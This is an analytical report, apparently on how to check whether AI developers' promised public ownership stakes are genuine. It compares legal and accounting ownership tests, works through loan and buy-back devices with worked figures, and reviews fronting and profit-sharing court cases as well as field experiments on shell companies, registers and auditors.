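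The tests differ over warrants, which are contractual rights to receive shares later. Rule 13d-3 generally counts them if the holder can exercise them within sixty days, whatever the exercise price. Accountants applying IFRS 10 ignore an option that the holder has no reason to exercise, but count one that is clearly profitable and can be exercised before shareholders could next meet and change course. The South African codes give credit only if the votes and income belong irrevocably to the holder before it takes up the shares. By that standard, the OpenAI Foundation's rights to further shares would count only if they already carried votes and income.

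### Devices that make a stake nominal

Lawyers can weaken a stake in many ways, but most of them are versions of the following devices.

- **A loan from the issuer.** The company that issues the shares lends the holder the purchase price and takes the dividends as repayment. The loan may look like something else. Preference shares with a fixed return can work as debt, and the South African codes treat them as an ordinary loan when they do.
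- **Missing or borrowed votes.** The shares may carry no vote, or the holder may sign a proxy that lets someone else cast it.
- **A buy-back option at cost.** The company can take the shares back at their original price, so any increase in value belongs to the company whenever it chooses to act.
- **Vetoes.** The holder needs the company's consent before it distributes money, changes its advisers or votes on particular matters.
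- **Limits on sale.** The holder may sell only with consent, only to the company or only after a distant date.
- **A board that the issuer chooses.** The holder has full rights on paper, but the people who exercise them owe their seats to the company.
- **Later dilution.** The company issues new shares to others.

Dilution reduces a holder's voting percentage, but it reduces the value of the stake only if the new shares are issued for less than they are worth. In the earlier invented example, a children's charity's stake in a $20 billion company fell from 10% to 8%. If the buyers pay the full $5 billion for the new shares, the company is worth $25 billion and the charity's stake is still worth $2 billion. If the company gives the new shares to its managers for free, the stake is worth $1.6 billion. Verifiers therefore need to know the price of the new shares as well as their number.

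### A 10% stake on credit

Suppose a company worth $100 billion announces that a trust for the public will own 10% of it. The trust has no money, so the company issues it the shares in exchange for a $10 billion IOU at 8% annual interest. The company pays no dividends, interest accumulates on the debt, and if the trust cannot repay it, the company can claim only the shares.

After five years, the trust owes $10 billion × 1.08⁵, or about $14.7 billion. What it can call its own depends on how fast the company has grown:

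| Growth per year | Value of the stake | Debt | Left for the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12.8 billion | $14.7 billion | Nothing |
| 8% | $14.7 billion | $14.7 billion | Nothing |
| 20% | $24.9 billion | $14.7 billion | $10.2 billion |

At 5% growth, the company could truthfully say that the trust's shares had gained $2.8 billion, yet the trust would have nothing to spend. In general, with growth *h*, loan interest *r* and *t* years, the part of the stake that the trust owns free of debt is

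$$1-\left(\frac{1+r}{1+h}\right)^{t}$$

or zero if this is negative. At 20% growth it comes to 41% after five years, equal to 4.1% of the company instead of the 10% in the announcement.

Dividends would not help much on these terms. If the shares paid 2% of their value each year alongside 5% growth, the trust would earn about $1.2 billion in dividends over the five years. All of it would go to the lender, and the debt of $13.3 billion would still exceed the value of the shares.

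If the company also has the right to buy the shares back at cost, then at 20% growth it pays $10 billion for shares worth $24.9 billion. The trust uses the $10 billion to repay part of its loan from the company and still owes $4.7 billion, which the company writes off because it can claim only the shares. The company recovers the entire gain, and the trust ends with nothing, whatever the growth rate.

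### What each test would conclude

Assume first that independent trustees hold the shares, vote as they please and may sell if they repay the loan.

The FATF test identifies the trustees, the people who set up the trust and its beneficiaries as a class, whether the company grows at 5% or 20%. The loan makes no difference either, because the definition depends on who the people are, not how much they have. The trust's 10% stake in the company is below the usual 25% threshold, so a list of the company's own beneficial owners could omit the people behind the stake.

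Rule 13d-3 attributes the full 10% to the trustees because they can vote and sell the shares. A filing would show the same holding whether the stake was worth $10.2 billion to the trust or nothing. If a founder held the buy-back right and could use it within sixty days, the founder would also count as a beneficial owner. The rule works less well when the company holds the right, because US law exempts a company's purchases of its own shares from these ownership reports.

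Under IFRS 10, a 10% holding would not by itself give the trust control of the company. It matters more whether the company controls the trust, and it probably does not if the trustees are independent. As a lender, the company has variable returns, and at 5% growth it bears the whole shortfall of $1.9 billion, but a lender's ordinary safeguards do not count as power over the trust.

The buy-back right changes that, because IFRS 10 requires accountants to consider call rights built into an entity's design and to identify the decisions that significantly affect its returns. In one example, an entity only collects debts, and the one decision that matters is what to do when a debtor defaults. Whoever makes that decision has power over the entity, even before any debtor defaults. By analogy, the company's decision whether to take the shares back matters more to this trust than anything its trustees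 can do, which gives an accountant a good argument that the company controls it.

The scorecard fits if the trust's beneficiaries take the place of black South Africans. The trust's 10% of the votes earns 4 × 10/25, or 1.6 points out of 4, and its 10% economic interest earns the same. Five years in, the timetable factor is 60%, which gives the following results for net value.

| Case | Debt-free share of the company | Net value score out of 8 |
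|---|---|---|
| 10% stake without a loan | 10% | 3.2 |
| Loan, 20% growth | 4.1% | 2.2 |
| Loan, 5% growth | None | 0 |
| Loan, 20% growth, buy-back at cost | None | 0 if the valuation reflects the buy-back |

Without a loan, a 10% stake earns 3.2 points, exactly the required 40% of the maximum, so any significant debt pushes it below the minimum. At 20% growth, the trust is also behind the timetable in nearly every year. The formula deducts debts but does not account for a buy-back right. A verifier who used the market price would therefore record 2.2 points for a stake that is worth nothing to the trust, and would have to rely on the principle of substance over form to correct the score.

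The scorecard slightly undervalues the trust's position, which resembles an option to buy the shares at a price that rises by 8% a year. An option can be valuable even when exercising it today would bring in nothing. If the loan had ten years left, a trust with no net value today might still do well from a late boom, and the scorecard would not count that chance.

Much of this reverses if there is no buy-back right but the company appoints the trustees and can dismiss them at will. The trustees are then the company's agents under IFRS 10, so the company controls the trust and must include it in the group accounts, where the trust's shares count as the group's holding of its own shares. Under Rule 13d-3, the company at least arguably shares the trustees' voting power. The net value score stays the same because the formula does not depend on who chose the trustees.

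The loan and the trustees therefore need separate checks. A trust could pass the control test and have no money, or pass the net value test and have trustees who do whatever the company tells them. An outsider who can see only one document would learn most from the loan agreement if the promise is about money, and from the trust deed if it is about power.

### What the tests miss

The largest gap in these tests is informal influence. A charity may receive all its income from a developer, use the same lawyers and hope for another gift next year. The charity has no contractual duty to vote a certain way, but it has reason not to vote against the developer. Under IFRS 10, such dependence is a sign of power only in combination with other rights. Rule 13d-3 is broad enough to cover an unwritten understanding, but somebody has to prove that the understanding exists.

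Under IFRS 10, voting records can help show who has power over an entity, but they are not conclusive. A trust that has voted with management for ten years may be obedient, or it may have agreed each time. The standard also gives full weight to rights that the holder may never use. That is reasonable for accounts, but a promise of independent oversight could satisfy the standard even if the overseers remained passive for decades.

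The results of these tests can also become outdated. The South African score describes the company on the date of measurement. Accountants have to reassess control when the facts change, such as when a borrower breaks a loan condition and the lender gains new powers, but outsiders may not learn of the change until the next annual report. A reader who relies on an old filing can miss proxies granted or shares issued since then.

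None of the tests shows whether the beneficiaries have received anything, either. Net value comes closest, but it measures what the stake is worth and does not record payments to them.

### Limits with honest reasons

Companies and their lawyers can fairly object that many of these devices are ordinary business terms. A lender usually takes security over whatever the loan paid for. Someone with no capital may be able to acquire a stake only on credit, and the South African timetable allows for this by giving more than eight years for the debt to be cleared. Under Rule 13d-3, a bank or similar institution that takes shares as security in good faith does not become their beneficial owner until the borrower defaults and the lender decides to use its rights.

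There can also be good reasons to limit voting and sale. If a charity sold 10% of a company in a single week, the price would fall, hurting the charity and the other shareholders. American tax law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a business's voting stock, so a large gift may have to be in non-voting shares. A company may also want to know who will own the shares next, particularly if its technology is dangerous.

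Under IFRS 10, protective rights concern fundamental changes or exceptional circumstances, and they guard the holder's interest without giving it power over the company. Examples include a lender's right to seize assets after a default and a minority shareholder's right to approve the issue of new shares, which a trust could use to defend itself against dilution. If a trust can only block exceptional transactions, its rights are protective, and a company that advertises them as control is overstating the trust's power.

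The details of a restriction usually show whether the honest explanation fits. A six-month ban on sales after a stock market listing is normal if other large holders face the same terms, but a permanent ban that applies only to the charity needs a reason. One possible reason is that the company would lose credit for the gift if the charity sold. The South African codes reduce the incentive to ban sales by letting a company keep part of its score after a holder leaves, provided the holder kept the shares for at least three years and built up net value.

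Buying shares back at cost is normal in employee share plans, where it stops someone who leaves after a few months from keeping a reward meant for years of work. That reason doesn't apply to a trust for the public, which isn't an employee. If the company worries that the shares might end up with a hostile buyer, a right to repurchase them at the market price would prevent that and leave the gain with the trust.

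## Court and regulator cases of ownership on paper only

Court cases show which documents and witnesses have exposed arrangements that existed only on paper. Many come from South Africa, where some companies have used nominal black shareholders to win state contracts, a practice known there as "fronting". In two American cases, about a Hollywood film and an employee share plan, people had real legal rights but still got a poor deal. None of the cases involves an AI developer.

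### The offence of fronting

South African prosecutors once had to charge fronting as ordinary fraud, which meant proving intention, misrepresentation and actual or potential harm. The trade minister blamed the poor conviction rate on this standard, according to *Interpretation of "Fronting Practice"* (2019), a case note in a South African law journal. The Parliament of South Africa's *BEE Amendment Act* (2013) therefore made fronting a specific offence and created the B-BBEE Commission to regulate the empowerment policy. The changes took effect in October 2014.

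The act defines fronting as any arrangement that "directly or indirectly undermines or frustrates" its objectives, in the words that the law firm Hogan Lovells quotes. It then gives four examples:

- A company appoints black people but discourages or prevents them from taking a substantial part in its core work.
- The money that a company earns through its empowerment status does not reach black people in the ratio set out in the legal documents.
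- A company signs up a black person to improve its status without giving that person the economic benefits that normally go with the position.
- A company improves its status through an agreement with another business, and the agreement restricts that business's suppliers or customers, the business lacks the resources to keep going, or the two did not bargain at arm's length.

An individual faces up to ten years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. Both may also be barred from doing business with the state for ten years, according to the law firm Werksmans. Ignorance is a weak defence, because the act treats people as knowing what they reasonably ought to have known.

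The commission opened in April 2016 and received about 180 complaints in its first year, according to Cox Yeats' *Complaints of fronting*. The commission later said that more than 80% of its complaints concerned fronting. According to an early tally in Bizcommunity, it issued findings against 45 companies and declined 63 complaints because they lacked merit or fell outside its powers. Engineering News' *Fronting still a major issue in delivering on economic transformation, says commission* reported that by 2020 the commission had started seven court cases and six organisations had asked the High Court to review its decisions.

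The commission must finish an investigation within a year of receiving a complaint but often misses this deadline, according to TimesLIVE's *BEE fronters evade justice as watchdog lacks bite* (2026). Companies then use the delay to challenge the result. The High Court overturned about five of the commission's cases in 2023/24, ruling that the commission had exceeded its authority in some findings.

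### Viking Pony and the 70% shareholding

Viking Pony Africa Pumps installed machinery at water and sewage works around Cape Town. Its records showed that black shareholders owned 70% of the company, against 30% at its rival Hidro-Tech Systems, and this earned Viking extra points when it bid for public contracts. According to the Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment in *Viking Pony Africa Pumps v Hidro-Tech Systems* (2010), the points were available only for shareholders who took an active part in management and had control in proportion to their stake.

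Hidro-Tech had suspected for years that Viking was a front for Bunker Hill Pumps, a sister company that had the same address and only white shareholders. It had no evidence until it hired two people who had left the group, both of whom swore affidavits. Johannes James, who is black, had been a director of Viking and owned 35% of it until 2006. Heinie Zandberg, who is white, had worked for Viking and been a director of Bunker Hill with a 10% stake.

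James said he received R47,000 (rand) in dividends over three years, and R23,000 for his shares when he left. According to the complaint, Viking's net profit was about R1.5 million a year, 35% of which is R525,000. A company can keep its profits instead of paying them out, but that should make its shares more valuable, and James's sale price did not appear to reflect this. Daniel Mosea, James's brother-in-law, bought the shares, which brought his stake in Viking to 70%. He replied that the price had been about R40,000 before deductions for loans and the cost of a disciplinary hearing against James.

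In the Cape Provincial Division's *Hidro-Tech Systems (Pty) Ltd v City of Cape Town and Others* (2008), the judge compared both prices with Viking's turnover of more than R49 million in the 18 months to August 2006. He also found it significant that James had been paid with company cheques, although Mosea was supposed to be the buyer.

The salaries followed the same pattern. James earned R5,600 a month as a director, while Zandberg, an employee, earned R23,500 and had a company credit card and a petrol card. Mosea answered that he had earned about R200,000 in the year to February 2008. The judge noted that R12,000 of this was for serving on the board and none came from his shares.

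James also said that he had taken no part in meaningful decisions and had never seen the financial statements. Viking's three other shareholders, who each held 10%, sat on its board and were also directors of Bunker Hill. According to the affidavits, most of the profit from the contracts went to Bunker Hill.

Viking tried to rebut this with board minutes and a shareholders' agreement from 2004. The judge concluded from Viking's own papers, and from allegations it had not denied, that neither James nor Mosea had managed the company or controlled it to the extent their shares implied. On appeal, however, both sides agreed that he should not have weighed the evidence. The legal question was whether the complaint obliged the City of Cape Town to act. The appeal judges held that it did, and in November 2010 the Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court, unanimously dismissed a further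 appeal. The case therefore established that officials must act on a credible complaint, but the courts did not decide whether Viking was a front.

The City had handled the complaint badly. It passed the letters to the firm that ran its supplier database, which did not check beyond a company's stated shareholding. The official in charge of tenders recorded legal advice not to "involve the City". He told the court that the City could not keep track of every shareholders' agreement and flow of money between related companies.

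He was right about the difficulty, but the City could have asked Viking for proof. The first judge saw no undue hardship in making a company justify a status it had claimed for its own benefit. The Constitutional Court held that a "reasonable suspicion" is enough to require officials to respond, as the blog Constitutionally Speaking reports, and that stronger information calls for stronger action. The City had started to investigate by the time of a later ruling on costs.

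### Swifambo and the locomotives

In 2011, the Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA), a state body, asked for bids to supply locomotives. Swifambo Rail Leasing, a black-owned company, won the contract, which was worth about R3.5 billion. Swifambo was 20 days old when it bid and had never worked in the rail industry, according to GroundUp's *Appeal Court strikes down infamous locomotive contract*. The locomotives came from Vossloh, a Spanish manufacturer that could not bid because it was not based in South Africa.

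The contract between Swifambo and Vossloh was the decisive evidence. Swifambo's only duty under it was to accept the locomotives and hand them to PRASA. Vossloh did all the work, controlled every aspect of the project and appointed the members of Swifambo's steering committee, as *Interpretation of "Fronting Practice"* recounts. Swifambo did not know who Vossloh's suppliers were and had to destroy Vossloh's confidential information when the project ended. It gained no skills or assets. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Appeal concluded that Swifambo's real role was to let Vossloh bid.

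Unlike James, Swifambo's owners received large payments from Vossloh's side for the use of their status. A check that looked only at whether money had reached the named owners would have missed the problem. The High Court called Swifambo a token participant and rejected its argument that no black person had lost out. In the judge's view, the deal exploited the people whom the empowerment act was meant to help. He also held that fronting does not require misrepresentation, so it can occur even when officials know exactly how the deal works.

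Some officials at PRASA did know. Vossloh had advised the agency on what it needed, and an unqualified employee then wrote specifications that matched Vossloh's locomotives. The locomotives turned out to be too tall for parts of the network. The irregularities came to light after a new board took over in 2014. Popo Molefe, its chairman, told the court that staff had concealed, removed or destroyed some of the records. Lucky Montana, the former chief executive, called the appeal ruling a travesty because the judges had criticised him without hearing him.

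Swifambo never disputed that corruption had secured the contract. It argued that it was an innocent bidder and that PRASA had waited too long to sue. In *Swifambo Rail Leasing (Pty) Limited v Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa* (2018), the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected both defences and confirmed the cancellation. Nobody was convicted of fronting, because this was a civil case and the parties had signed the contract before the new fronting offence took effect.

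After the contract was cancelled, PRASA was unlikely to get a full refund because Swifambo was in liquidation by the time the Constitutional Court refused to hear a last appeal, as Mining Weekly's *Swifambo appeal has ‘no reasonable prospects of success’* reported. PRASA had paid the company R2.6 billion according to Engineering News' *Swifambo loses SCA bid to retain R3.5bn tall trains Prasa tender* (2018), or nearly R4 billion according to Politicsweb's *Molefe* (2017). Engineering News reported that 13 of the 70 locomotives had been delivered, though Swifambo had claimed 25 in court.

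### Buchwald v Paramount: a hit film without a profit

A binding promise of profits can still yield nothing, depending on how the contract defines profit. In 1983 Paramount Pictures signed a contract with the producer Alain Bernheim for a story by the humorist Art Buchwald about an African king who visits the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Buchwald was to get $65,000 and 1.5% of the net profits of any resulting film, and Bernheim $200,000 and 17.5%. Five years later Paramount released *Coming to America*, a box office hit that credited the story to its star, Eddie Murphy.

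Judge Harvey Schneider ruled in January 1990 that the film was based on Buchwald's story, which entitled the two men to 19% of the net profits. Paramount's executives testified that there were no net profits and that none were likely soon. An appeal court then unsealed 13 financial documents that Paramount had wanted to keep secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Murphy Movie Made Millions But Stayed in Red, Studio Ledgers Say* reported that Murphy had a salary of $8 million and 15% of the film rentals, which are a share of the film's income before costs. His production company had already received more than $13 million.

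In December 1990 Schneider found seven provisions of Paramount's net-profit formula unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. Under one of them, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, Paramount added 15% to the film's costs for the studio's overhead and another 15% for the overhead of Murphy's company, charging "overhead on overhead". If each charge applies on top of the other, $10 million of spending becomes about $13.2 million of cost. Schneider also objected to the charges for advertising overhead and interest.

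Buchwald's auditors had begun examining the studio's books after the first ruling, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. But the formula was written into the contract, so an auditor could have confirmed that Paramount had applied it correctly and still arrived at zero. Opening the books helped because it showed how much other people had received before the two men's share began. The evidence was still hard to use, and Schneider called the material from both sides "ephemeral" and warned that he might appoint his own expert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buchwald-Case Warning* (1990).

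Paramount had a reasonable defence. Its formula was standard in Hollywood, and the studio accused the judge of rewriting a contract that both men had signed. Its lawyer argued that the film had been expensive to make. Schneider eventually awarded Bernheim less than 1% of the film's gross profits, assuming these reached $100 million, so the award was below $1 million.

An AI developer's promise to share "net profits" would need to be read the same way if it defined profit itself instead of using the figure in the company's audited accounts.

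### An employee plan that paid too much

American companies often give their staff a stake through an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that buys shares on the employees' behalf, usually with borrowed money. If the trust pays too much, the employees end up with more debt than the shares justify, and the sellers keep the difference. American law therefore forbids the plan from paying more than fair value when it buys from company insiders.

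*Brundle v. Wilmington Trust* (2019), a case in the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, concerned an employee stock ownership plan at Constellis, a private security contractor. The owners sold the company to the plan in December 2013 for about $200 million, and Wilmington Trust approved the price as the plan's trustee. Tim Brundle, a member of the plan, sued Wilmington Trust two years later.

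The trial judge found that the plan had overpaid by about $29.8 million, and the appeal court upheld the award. Wilmington had hired professional valuers and argued that it had relied on them in good faith, but the judge found that it had not questioned the management's growth forecasts closely enough or followed up an earlier, lower valuation. The price also included a premium for control, which in the judge's view the plan had not really acquired, even though the employees owned the whole company on paper.

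### Who raised the alarm

| Case | Device | Who raised the alarm | Main evidence | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking Pony | Black shareholders with little pay or power (alleged) | A competitor, through two former directors | Affidavits, then Viking's own accounts and minutes | About 5 years from James's first shares to the complaint | Court ordered the City to act |
| Swifambo | Black-owned company bidding for a foreign manufacturer | A new board at the customer | The supply contract | About 2 years from the award | Contract cancelled, refund doubtful |
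| Buchwald | A definition of net profit that produced zero | The people owed the money | The contract formula and unsealed ledgers | About 7 years from the contract to the ruling on the formula | Court replaced the formula with an award |
| Constellis | An inflated price for shares and control | A member of the plan | The trustee's valuation file | About 2 years from the sale to the lawsuit | $29.8 million in damages |

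The delays start and end at different points, so they are only a rough guide. Still, in each case somebody had a personal or official reason to complain. Hidro-Tech was losing contracts, Buchwald, Bernheim and Brundle believed they had been shortchanged, and PRASA's new board had inherited a fleet it couldn't use. Fewer people have such a reason to complain about AI developers' promises to the public, since no particular person is due the money and a rival developer loses nothing if a charity's stake turns out to exist only on paper.

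Insiders matter for the same reason. The share register in Viking's case correctly listed James and Mosea as shareholders, so checking it again would not have helped. The useful facts were in payslips, dividend records and the memories of two people who had left. Former directors of a trust or foundation could provide similar evidence about an AI developer, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents them.

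### What the record leaves out

Court cases exclude undiscovered schemes and overrepresent those that went wrong for somebody. IOL's *Mining, transport, construction sectors found to have most B-BBEE fronting cases* reports that the commission has found black participants who took part in fronting willingly, and a well-paid front has no reason to complain. The commission has also found ownership schemes and trusts whose participants did not exist, so there was no participant to complain.

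Even the schemes that the commission discovers may not become public. The act restricts what the commission can publish, and its head at the time, Zodwa Ntuli, complained about this limit in the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Trade, Industry and Competition on cases of fronting*. Several companies resolved their complaints through mediation or similar procedures instead of a trial. A ruling may also decide less than its reputation suggests, as the one in *Viking Pony* did.

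Enforcement could also deter honest partners because of how the offence is worded. BusinessLIVE's *Court gives guidelines on new fronting practice definition* (2017) called the definition "broad, vague and ambiguous" and warned that it could clash with the official empowerment codes. *Interpretation of "Fronting Practice"* agrees that the Swifambo contract deserved cancellation but criticises the High Court judge for relying on the part of the definition about restrictions on suppliers and customers. The case note traces this wording to rules about selling off part of a business. Read literally, it could cover an honest black-owned distributor that has agreed to buy from a single manufacturer. Because partners could go to prison over things they merely ought to have known, a cautious lawyer might advise them not to sign.

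This worry is plausible, and the commission's defeats in court suggest that it does sometimes overreach. It is much harder to say how many partnerships it has prevented, because deals that were never signed, like undetected frauds, leave little trace. Ordinary distributors have little to fear from either judgment, because Swifambo, unlike them, brought no staff, skills or facilities to its contract. But critics who treat every restriction on a donated stake as proof of a sham could similarly discourage AI developers from making commitments, because a company that has promised nothing can't be accused of breaking a promise.

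## Field experiments and register data on hidden owners and auditors

Researchers have tried to measure how often owners stay hidden and how often auditors ignore problems, which court cases cannot show. They have posed as customers and counted every reply, or repeated auditors' measurements. They studied incorporation firms, banks, factories and village road projects, so applying their results to an AI developer takes some care.

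### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business and exists mainly to hold assets or bank accounts. Most are lawful, but FATF's rules require that the authorities can find out who is behind them. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set companies up ask their customers for identity documents.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies ask customers for identification. They compiled a list of 3,773 firms through web searches and sent 7,466 emails to 182 countries under the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant said he wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and the required documents. The researchers randomly varied the rest of the email. In the control version, the customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden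 or New Zealand. In other versions, he worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, had links that suggested terrorist financing, quoted the identification rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

A firm counted as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document. In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any document. Counting unanswered emails, a customer had to approach about 12 firms to get one offer of an untraceable company.

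Unexpectedly, anonymous shell companies were easiest to get in rich countries. A customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in rich countries complied least with the rules on identifying customers. American firms did especially badly. Of 1,722 in a separate US sample, 10 asked for certified documents, and 41.5% of those that replied asked for no identification.

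More than three-quarters of the emails in the US sample got no reply, compared with about half elsewhere. If firms stayed silent to turn away suspicious customers, the rules would be working better than the replies suggest. To check, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had little to do with caution.

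The next table shows how firms in the international sample, which included only a few American ones, reacted to different customers.

| Email | Offered a company without documents | Asked for certified documents | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Identification rules quoted | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
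| Extra payment offered | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Quoting the rules made no significant difference, so ignorance of the rules was not the main problem. The corrupt-looking customer was less likely to get an answer than the Swedish customer, but just as likely to get an offer without documents and less likely to be asked for certified ones.

Firms offered a premium were almost five percentage points less likely to demand certified documents. But offers without any documents also fell, though by an amount that could be chance. The last row therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Findley and his colleagues draw from it, that money can persuade many firms to break the rules.

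Threatening enforcement worked a little better, but only in the United States. When the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforced disclosure, offers without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Demands for certified documents stayed at 0.36%, and more firms did not answer. The threat seems to have made American firms warier of the customer but no better at identifying him.

The experiment had limits besides non-response. The researchers did not buy any companies, so they recorded only what firms said they would require, and some firms might have asked for more before completing a sale. They also found the firms through web searches, because many countries have no official list of such firms.

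### Ten years of new rules

Governments tightened their laws on ownership considerably after the first emails went out. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report on a second round of about 5,400 emails, sent in 2020 and 2021. Offers that required no documents rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%, which could mean some firms had become more careful.

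The researchers call the comparison tentative because they searched harder for firms the second time and the industry had changed in between. The number of approaches needed to get an untraceable company fell from 11 to 10, too small a change to show that such companies became easier to obtain. But there was no visible improvement, which ten years of reform should have produced.

The same paper compares countries' laws in 2010 with how firms behaved in the first round. Firms in countries with stricter laws asked for identification more often, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. The United States was the biggest exception, with firms asking for identification much less often than its laws would suggest.

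### Banks

Using a shell company usually requires a bank account, so banks provide a second chance to identify the owner. In a later experiment, reported in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real companies and asked banks to open accounts for them. The experiment involved a dozen companies, 5,000 banks and more than 15,000 emails, according to the summary of its replication data. Some companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, while others looked innocuous. The researchers also varied the revenue each company claimed.

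Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they distinguished only slightly between risky and harmless companies, and larger revenues did not sway them. A bank weighing profit against danger should have reacted to both. Findley and colleagues think the banks were following habits and standard procedures instead. If so, a foundation's or trust's bank account is weak evidence that anyone has looked closely at who controls it.

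### The British register and its unchecked entries

Since 2016, most British companies have had to declare their "people with significant control" to a public register run by Companies House, a government agency. People usually qualify by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes. They also qualify if they can appoint or remove most of the directors, or have significant influence by other means. Anyone can search the register for free.

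For years, nobody checked the entries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues mention a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ, listed as living in "Heaven". The campaign group Global Witness analysed the whole register in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) and found more than 300,000 companies that declared no controlling person. It also found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, five people who were listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them, and companies that owned each other in a circle, so tracing their ownership never led to a person.

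Not all of these entries were dishonest. A company with five equal shareholders has nobody above 25%, so it can correctly declare that it has no controlling person. Many of the infants were probably adults who had typed the wrong year of birth. The analysis therefore shows how many entries needed checking, but not how many concealed something. The analysis was possible only because the register was open, which let outsiders download all the entries and look for patterns that no single entry would reveal.

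Companies House mostly filed what it received until March 2024, when the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it the power to query and reject information. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and controlling persons to prove their identity, with existing ones to follow over the next year. They can do so through a government website or an authorised agent, such as an accountant.

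This should stop people from registering Mr XXXXXX, and it makes using a stranger's name riskier. It doesn't establish that the person in the entry controls the company. Ana's cousin would pass because his passport is genuine. To catch him, someone would have to see the dividends leave his account or read the messages in which she told him how to vote.

### Who may look

A 2018 directive required European Union members to open their beneficial ownership registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement, ruling that general public access interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, quickly closed their registers to the public.

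A 2024 EU directive replaced general access with access for people who have a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering and related crimes. Journalists, campaign groups and academics working on these subjects qualify, and member states had until July 2026 to put the access rules into their laws. A newspaper investigating a trust can therefore apply, but an ordinary citizen who only wants to know who is behind a public promise has no general right of access under EU law, though national law may still grant one.

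American law has moved further from disclosure. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. Law enforcement and certain other users could access the database, but the public never could. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted all companies formed in the United States and American owners of foreign companies. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, with some exceptions.

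The change has a limited effect on AI developers' promises. The act had always exempted companies that file reports with the SEC, most charities, and large operating companies, those with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in US sales and a US office. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above those thresholds. The rule matters more for the small companies through which a developer, a founder or a trust might hold shares.

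### Auditors who work for the people they audit

A declaration is more useful if someone independent checks it, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Factories had a reason to choose lenient auditors, and auditors who wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient.

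*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports a trial that changed these incentives. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the audits, chosen at random. In the second year, the assigned auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

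Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant met the standard. The better information also led plants to cut their emissions.

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed because the researchers changed the auditors' assignment, pay and re-checks together. An auditor assigned at random who expects no re-check might be lazy instead of biased, and one who expects a re-check might report honestly even when the client pays him. Copying only the cheapest part of the package may therefore not produce the same result.

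The trial also had the unusual advantage that re-checkers could measure the same chimney with their own instruments and compare their readings with the auditor's. The regulator could compare both with a set limit.

### Certain audits on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied the chance of an audit across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads, typically with a grant of around $8,800. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction that their project would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. To make the threat believable, auditors visited one village during construction in each subdistrict where officials had been told this.

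Olken needed his own measure of theft, since he couldn't rely on the villages' accounts or the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Some material always gets lost in building, so Olken built four short test roads and measured every truckload to find out how much was lost. He then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent.

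On average, about 24% of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical project, by narrowing the gaps in both materials and wages. But almost 20% was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Olken's explanation is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would not have proved a crime, and that prosecutions were rare.

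Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. Olken interprets this as replacing one form of corruption with another. The evidence is only suggestive, but checking a single line in a company's accounts might similarly shift misconduct elsewhere.

In some villages Olken tried public oversight, with or without the auditors. His team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some places added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, because workers knew what they were owed and had reason to complain. But materials made up about three-quarters of the cost, and nobody in particular lost out when a road had too little gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them without the village government's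 involvement.

A promise to benefit humanity is more like the gravel than the wages, so publishing a report and inviting comments may achieve little.

### Known names and empty rights

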